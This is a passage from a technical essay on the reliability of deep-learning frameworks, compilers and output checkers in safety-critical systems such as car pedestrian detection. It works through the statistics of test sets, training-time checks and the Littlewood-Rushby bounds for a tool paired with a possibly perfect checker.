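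In practice they don't know this, because the true accuracy varies from run to run. If its standard deviation is 0.3 points, the total uncertainty of a single run's score is √(0.3² + standard error²).

| Test images | Standard error of the test (points) | With variation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

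Beyond about 10,000 test images, adding more hardly helps to catch errors made in training, and only more training runs would help. This explains why most of the planted faults that produced no error message left accuracy within its usual range.

If we judge the model alone and 94.7% is good enough, the cause of the missing 0.3 points doesn't matter. This reasoning holds as long as the evaluation is correct, the test inputs resemble real ones, and the failures are spread evenly enough for an average to be meaningful.

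### Faults shared by training and evaluation

Teams often evaluate a network in the same framework they used to train it. Suppose a function in that framework shifts every image by a few pixels when it resizes them. The network trains on shifted images and scores well on shifted test images, but in the car it receives correctly resized ones. Its failure rate on the road can therefore differ from the rate measured in the test, even if that measurement was accurate for the test images.

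Engineers can avoid this by testing the exact file that will go into the car, on the car's computer, with raw camera recordings. Durand and colleagues calculate their final scores on the converted model, which runs on software such as Nvidia's TensorRT rather than PyTorch.

The program that counts the errors should also be independent. It can read the network's outputs from a file and compare them with the labels in a few dozen lines of code, without the framework. A second engineer can check that much code by hand, then run it on ten made-up predictions, seven of them correct, to see whether it reports 70% accuracy.

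But independent code cannot correct a wrong label. It can also repeat a mistake if both programmers misunderstood the same definition, for example which pedestrians count as too distant to matter. In general,

real failure rate ≤ counted failure rate + probability that the evaluation passes a failure

If one image in 1,000 shows a pedestrian whom both the labellers and the network missed, the second term is 0.001, and running more tests with the same labelling process will not reduce it.

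### Conditions missing from the test

A test set gives no direct evidence about conditions it doesn't contain. A system's operational design domain defines the conditions in which it has to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this definition must also guide how the data used to develop the model are selected and collected. If the definition omits low winter sun, the training and test data will probably both lack it.

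Targeted tests can fill the gaps that engineers know about. To find framework defects, it makes sense to choose inputs that make the software run different code, such as images with an odd width, very dark images full of zeros or a batch containing a single image. But these tests will miss a defect with an unexpected trigger. For instance, the simulation of runway approaches varied only distance and angle, so it could not have found a fault that depends on the runway's colour.

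Formal verification can cover every input within a defined range. For example, a verifier might prove that a network will still detect the pedestrian in a particular image if each pixel's brightness changes by up to two levels. Like a test, the proof applies to the finished weights, regardless of how the framework produced them.

Durand and colleagues reported in 2023 that formal verifiers were slow and worked only on small, simple networks. Some had worked on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, but verifiers could not handle the large networks used for vision. Most methods also covered only small changes to pixels, not changes in brightness or scale across the whole image. No one can define all images of a pedestrian precisely enough for a proof, so proofs are limited to particular images and give little assurance about others.

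### Harm that an average hides

A defect can make a network perform much worse for a small group with little effect on its overall performance. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 pedestrians in a test set use wheelchairs. A correct network misses 2% of all pedestrians, but a defect makes it miss 20% of the wheelchair users.

| | Expected misses without defect | Expected misses with defect |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users (100) | 2 | 20 |
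| Other pedestrians (4,900) | 98 | 98 |
| Total (5,000) | 100 | 118 |

The total number of misses has a standard deviation of about 10, so 118 misses would not be very surprising. When misses among wheelchair users are counted separately, 20 is unmistakably high.

*Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) includes such separate counts in a ten-step validation process from Airbus and the Technical University of Madrid. The example network predicts how close fuselage panels are to six kinds of failure, on a scale from 0 (extreme risk) to 5. On about a million test points, its predictions for one kind of failure matched the true values almost perfectly (R² = 0.999). But a few errors were far too large to fit a bell curve, and some of them dangerously underestimated the risk. The errors also varied much more at a few stringers (the beams that run along the fuselage) than at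 the rest.

The process checks the test data before it measures any errors. It divides the data into about 800 groups by categories such as position on the fuselage, then measures the distance from each test point to the nearest training point in its group. A point that is too close makes the test too easy, and one that is too far lies where training data are scarce. At least 95% of the test points must be at an acceptable distance.

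The last step gives each prediction an interval that should contain the true value at least 95% of the time. Lacasa and colleagues' results imply a minimum sample size for checking this, though they don't state one. They estimate one coverage rate at between 94.63% and 95.44%, a precision that would take about 11,000 independent points. Another estimate, between 94.68% and 95.09%, would take about 43,000.

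Those sample sizes are manageable, but a 5% error rate is far too high for many safety functions. To show that at most one point in 10,000 fails in each of 800 groups, a team needs 30,000 failure-free points per group, or 24 million in total. For 95% confidence that all 800 bounds hold at once, it needs about 77 million. Airbus can generate such data by simulation, but a carmaker has to label the pedestrians in its data. At ten seconds per label, 24 million labels would take about 67,000 hours.

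The team also has to decide which groups to examine. Lacasa and colleagues point out that the number of possible combinations doubles with each input variable, so the fuselage network's 26 variables give about 67 million. They suggest asking experts or ranking the variables by how much the predictions depend on them. Both methods are meant to find groups that matter physically, but a framework defect might affect a group of inputs that share only their image file size.

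### Checks during training

Some errors are easier to find while the framework is running than in the finished model. Four kinds of check look for different defects.

| Check | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical gradients | Wrong gradient for a tested operation | Wrong forward calculation, optimizer errors |
| Small problems with known answers | Errors in the loss, optimizer or learning rate | Errors that need large arrays, many GPUs or many steps |
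| Retraining elsewhere | Race conditions, errors specific to a chip or version | Errors common to both environments |
| Monitoring loss and weights | Sudden or large failures | Small errors that leave the curves smooth |

A numerical gradient check uses the definition of a gradient. Engineers move a weight slightly in both directions and see how much the loss *L* changes:

*g* ≈ (*L*(*w* + *h*) − *L*(*w* − *h*)) / 2*h*

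If *L* is *w*², *w* is 3 and *h* is 0.01, then (*L*(*w* + *h*) − *L*(*w* − *h*))/2*h* is (9.0601 − 8.9401)/0.02 = 6, which is the correct gradient. A framework that returns 5.4 has a fault. The check doesn't need a second framework, but it can't detect a wrong loss if the framework computes that loss's gradient correctly. It also needs precise arithmetic, because a 16-bit calculation could round away the small change in the loss. Engineers therefore usually run it in 64 bits, which may use different GPU code from the actual training.

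Checking every weight in a 25-million-weight network this way would take 50 million runs. Engineers can instead move all the weights at once in a random direction, which takes only two runs, but a single wrong gradient then has little effect on the result.

Engineers can test the whole training loop on small problems. If they train a model with one weight and one constant on points from the line *y* = 2*x* + 1, the weight should end up at 2 and the constant at 1. If they set the learning rate to zero partway through, the weights should stop changing. The second test would have caught the Keras bug in which the optimizer ignored a new learning rate. Neither test would reveal an error that occurs only in arrays with more than 256 entries.

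Retraining elsewhere can mean repeating the run exactly or comparing groups of runs. For an exact repeat, engineers fix the seeds, load the data in the same order and allow only deterministic GPU algorithms. Two runs on the same kind of machine should give identical weights, and any difference indicates a race condition, a hardware fault or an overlooked setting. Coakley and Gundersen used a short version of this check, repeating one pass through the training data on different machines in their cluster. The check misses deterministic defects, because they give the same wrong weights both times. The deterministic settings can also replace the GPU code that contains the defect, so they should stay on for the run that produces the final model.

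Retraining a model with a different framework version or chip will not give identical weights, so engineers have to compare average scores. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, ten runs in each environment give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.4 points. With one run in each, the difference would have to be about 1.2 points to have the same chance of being detected.

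Repeating only a random selection of steps, as in the one-step comparison of two frameworks, takes less compute. If a defect affects 1% of steps, 300 repeated steps have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected step. If it affects only one step in 100,000, the chance is 0.3%.

Monitoring software runs throughout training and adds little overhead. It can raise an alarm when gradients vanish or explode, or when the loss oscillates or stops falling. Bad data and poor settings cause the same symptoms, so an alarm doesn't show that the framework is defective. At ByteDance, the initial error of 0.00001 in the loss was far too small to trigger such an alarm.

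Exact rules are more sensitive than thresholds. Frozen weights must not change, a reloaded model must have the same weights as the saved one, and GPUs that hold copies of the same weights must still have identical copies after each update. A program can compare the weights bit for bit, with no tolerance for rounding. These checks would not have caught the ByteDance error if every GPU had received the same wrong update.

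## How do an estimate for the tool and a check of its output combine?

When a carmaker compiles its pedestrian-detection network and then checks the result, its safety argument can rely on the compiler rarely making errors, on the check rarely missing them, or on both.

| Argument | Claim | Possible evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rarely corrupts | At most 0.005 of jobs give a corrupted model | Clean jobs or tests that resemble the carmaker's own | Nobody would have noticed the corruptions |
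| The check rarely misses | At most 0.01 of corrupted models pass | Planted faults that the check caught, or a proof | Real corruptions are harder to detect than planted ones |
| Both together | At most 0.00005 of jobs give a corrupted model that passes | All of the above, and a reason to multiply | One mistake affects both the tool and the check |

The tool's 0.005 comes from the earlier example with 50 residual defects, and the check's 0.01 is equally illustrative. The check's figure does not depend on the tool's, so even if the compiler corrupted every model, at most one in 100 would pass the check. Multiplying the two figures gives a result 200 times lower than the check's alone, but the multiplication is easy to get wrong.

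The correct formula is

P(undetected corrupted model) = P(tool corrupts the model) × P(check misses it, given that it is corrupted)

The last term must describe the corruptions that this tool produces in real jobs. Suppose 1% of jobs use a rare number format, and the compiler corrupts half of these jobs and no others, so the corruption rate across all jobs is 0.005. The check misses every corruption in the rare format and none elsewhere. If engineers plant faults evenly across all jobs, they will measure a miss rate of 0.01 and calculate a probability of 0.00005 that a job produces a corrupted model that passes the check. But every model the compiler corrupts passes, so the true probability is 0.005. As with two frameworks that have trouble with the same inputs, the simple product leaves out a covariance, which is very hard to estimate.

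### When the checker may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which multiplying is safe. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, and the requirement was a failure probability of at most 0.001 per demand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might believe, without being certain, that it has no design faults.

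Littlewood and Rushby call a system perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates. Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex system A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple system B is not perfect. The protection fails only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then

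P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands alike. For a given value of *p*_A, B's imperfection therefore provides no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, and the two probabilities multiply:

P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

This works because *p*_B is the probability that B contains a flaw, which does not depend on how difficult a demand is. B's failure rate could not replace *p*_B, because the demands on which A fails tend to be difficult for B too.

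The proof has three conditions. Perfection must rule out failure on every demand, it must be a property of B as a whole, and *p*_B must describe the world and not just someone's knowledge of it. For the last condition, one can think of B as a random pick from the programs its developers' methods might have produced. A valid proof of correctness does not guarantee that B is perfect, because the specification behind the proof may be wrong.

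Littlewood and Rushby did not consider deep learning tools, so the following is an application of their result. The compiler takes the place of A, a job the place of a demand, and the checker the place of B. The checker is flawed if there is any corrupted model that it would pass. Then

P(undetected corrupted model) ≤ P(tool corrupts the model) × P(checker is flawed)

If the tool's probability of corrupting a model is at most 0.005 and the check's probability of missing a corrupted model is at most 0.01, the combined bound is 0.00005, or one job in 20,000. If nothing is known about the tool, its probability of corrupting a model could be 1, and the combined bound rises to 0.01.

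The bound does not add up over many jobs as an ordinary failure rate would. If the carmaker runs 1,000 jobs, the probability that at least one corrupted model passes is at most 0.01, the probability that the checker is flawed, because the same checker examines every model and a perfect one would catch every corrupted model. Independent risks of 0.00005 per job would instead add up to about 0.05. If the checker is flawed, however, all of the roughly five corrupted models could pass.

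### Which checks could be perfect?

A sampled test set is certainly flawed in this sense, because some corrupted models give wrong outputs only on images outside the sample. Its *p*_B is therefore 1, and the bound stays at 0.005. Such a test may still catch most errors, but using that in the argument requires a measured miss rate.

| Check | Could it be perfect? |
|---|---|
| Bit-for-bit comparison of saved and reloaded weights | Yes, for errors in saving and loading weights |
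| Proof that the compiled graph is equivalent to the original | Yes, for errors in the graph |
| Comparison of outputs on a sample of images | No, it covers only those images |
| Accuracy on a test set | No, small losses look like chance |
| Second framework | No, it is as complex as the first |

A checker can be perfect only for the errors it covers. Suppose 60% of the corruptions arise in the graph and 40% when the compiler turns the graph into machine code. A checker for graphs that has a 0.01 chance of being flawed gives a bound of

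0.003 × 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.00203

Nearly all of this comes from the errors that the checker does not cover, so a better proof would hardly help.

A perfect checker can also check the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines flight in 1997 on which a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as designed and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instruments as they tried to recover. A model checker with too wide a tolerance has a similar problem, even if its code is correct. Littlewood and Rushby would count this as a matter of reliability, not perfection, because the fit between the rule and the real danger varies from case to case. A carmaker can investigate false alarms before the model goes into a car, so they matter less than they did for those pilots.

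For simple, formally verified software, Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *p*_B between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. If final testing reveals a flaw in B, they want B replaced, because the claim of perfection has failed. This requirement is harsh for a checker with thousands of lines of handwritten rules, which is a good reason to keep checkers short.

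A clean record raises the probability that a checker is perfect, but not by much if a flawed checker would rarely miss a fault. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* treats this as a Bayesian problem, in which the assessor must state an initial probability that the software is perfect and how often it would fail if it were not. Suppose an assessor gives a checker a 0.1 probability of being flawed, and it then catches 100 different planted faults without missing any. If a flawed checker would miss 5% of such faults, the probability of a flaw falls to about 0.0007. If it would miss only one in 1,000, the probability falls only to 0.09.

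### Measuring a checker's miss rate

When a check cannot be perfect, engineers can measure its miss rate by planting faults in the compiler and counting how many of the corrupted models pass. They should run the check with its normal tolerance, and its designers should not know which faults to expect.

If the check catches all of 300 models with planted corruptions, its miss rate is at most 0.01 at 95% confidence. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.005 gives 0.00005 again, but here the 0.01 bounds the share of corruptions that the check misses. This multiplication is valid only if the planted corruptions resemble the real ones, a condition that the bound for a possibly perfect checker does not need.

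The 300 models must also come from enough different faults. If ten faults produced 30 models each, and the check catches either all or none of the models from a given fault, the engineers have only ten independent results. The miss rate could then be as high as 0.26.

Planted faults in deep learning programs have overlapped only modestly with real ones, so an allowance for the difference is sensible. Suppose 20% of real corruptions are unlike anything the engineers planted, and assume that the check misses all of them. The miss rate is then at most

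0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

and the combined probability is about 0.001, which is 20 times the original figure. The 20% is itself a judgement. Engineers can test it to some extent by undoing old bug fixes that they did not use when designing the check, and seeing whether it misses more of those bugs than of the planted ones.

### Doubts about the two numbers

Nobody knows the exact values of *p*_A and *p*_B, and an assessor's beliefs about them may depend on each other. For instance, an engineer who learns that the compiler's developers misread the definition of an operation may suspect that the checker's author misread it too. Littlewood and Rushby's proof does not remove this dependence, because it treats both values as known.

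*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) shows what an assessor can claim without describing the link between the two estimates. One result is that the assessor can multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. If the assessor is 95% confident that the tool corrupts at most 0.005 of models, and 95% confident that the checker's probability of being flawed is at most 0.01, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the combined probability is at most 0.00005.

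The remaining 10% can matter more than the 90%. In the worst case, the assessor is wrong about both numbers at once, and both are really 1. Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula for the average then gives

0.00005 × 0.95 + 0.005 × 0.05 + 0.995 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05

So the same beliefs are compatible with a 1 in 20 chance that the next job produces an undetected corrupted model. Few assessors are that pessimistic. If the assessor is certain that the tool corrupts at most 0.05 of models and that the probability of a flawed checker is at most 0.1, the bound on that chance falls to 0.0003.

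Some assessors multiply deliberately pessimistic numbers and hope that the pessimism makes up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that it does if each number is at least one standard deviation above the assessor's average estimate. If the averages are 0.005 and 0.01 and each standard deviation equals its average, the assessor would multiply 0.01 by 0.02 and get 0.0002. None of these results applies if the assessor has only failure rates for both sides. For that case, *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* also requires the assessor's probability that the dependence between the failures is "not worse than independence".

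Littlewood and Rushby's own solution is to put all shared doubts into one number, *C*, and to assume that both sides fail if any of those doubts is justified:

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B

For a well-designed protection system, they suggest 0.00001 for *C*, 0.001 for *p*_A and 0.01 for *p*_B, which gives a total of about 0.00002. Their *C* follows a limit that British nuclear regulation recommends for common-cause faults, no matter how good the evidence is. Reducing *p*_A and *p*_B to 0.0001 each would make their product negligible, but the total would still be about 0.00001 because of *C*.

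A carmaker's *C* is probably much larger. The compiler and the checker may read the same faulty file, or the carmaker may have built the checker with the compiler it checks. If *C* is 0.001, the bound is about 0.00105, and the tool and checker contribute only 0.00005 of it.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, criticises the assumption that an imperfect B always fails when A does. The assumption is safe for calculating a bound before any failures, but it can give absurd results afterwards. Suppose the compiler corrupts one model and the checker catches it. Under the assumption, a flawed checker would have missed that model, so this single catch would prove the checker perfect. Popov also finds that some predictions can be too optimistic when the assessor records only whether the whole system failed, not what each part did. A carmaker should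 therefore log every corruption that its checker catches and use each one to revise its estimate for the tool, but it should not treat a catch as proof that the checker is perfect.

### Is a doubtful number better than none?

One objection to all these calculations is that they make guesses look more precise than they are. If 0.005 and 0.01 could each be wrong by a factor of ten, their product could be anywhere from 0.0000005 to 0.005. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of the danger. Engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

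The arithmetic can also hide a broken assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by Graydon and Holloway, two critics of such methods, in which a system is safe if engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, the confidence in the system's safety calculated by one published method falls only from about 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby respond that assessors should reject an argument with such a doubtful assumption before calculating anything. Their own method also multiplies by the confidence in the assumption, which would give 0.009%.

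That multiplication can cancel the benefit of a second line of evidence. In another of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence in a claim about a program and static analysis (examining the code without running it) gives 90%. If the two are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.5%, giving 99.5% confidence. But if the assessor is only 90% confident that the two lines of evidence are adequate and independent, the combined confidence is 89.5%, lower than for testing alone.

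A company that releases a model relies on some number whether or not it writes one down. Suppose its safety argument can tolerate an undetected corrupted model in one job in 1,000, and its engineers make no claim about the compiler but describe their checker as "highly reliable". The release is then justified only if the probability that the checker is flawed is at most 0.001. If the engineers would not defend that figure to an assessor, they should not rely on the phrase either. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue in *Confidence* that a proper assessment of risk requires a number for confidence in the claim. Words can mislead as badly as numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure.

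A rough number can also show where more work would help. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives this as one reason to attach probabilities to safety claims, along with knowing when developers have done enough. In the carmaker's example with a *C* of 0.001, a compiler that fails a tenth as often would reduce the bound only from 0.00105 to about 0.001, while halving *C* would reduce it to 0.00055. The carmaker should therefore build the checker with a different compiler, or have someone else write its specification, before it collects more clean jobs. The advice would be the same if each of the three numbers were wrong by a factor of two.
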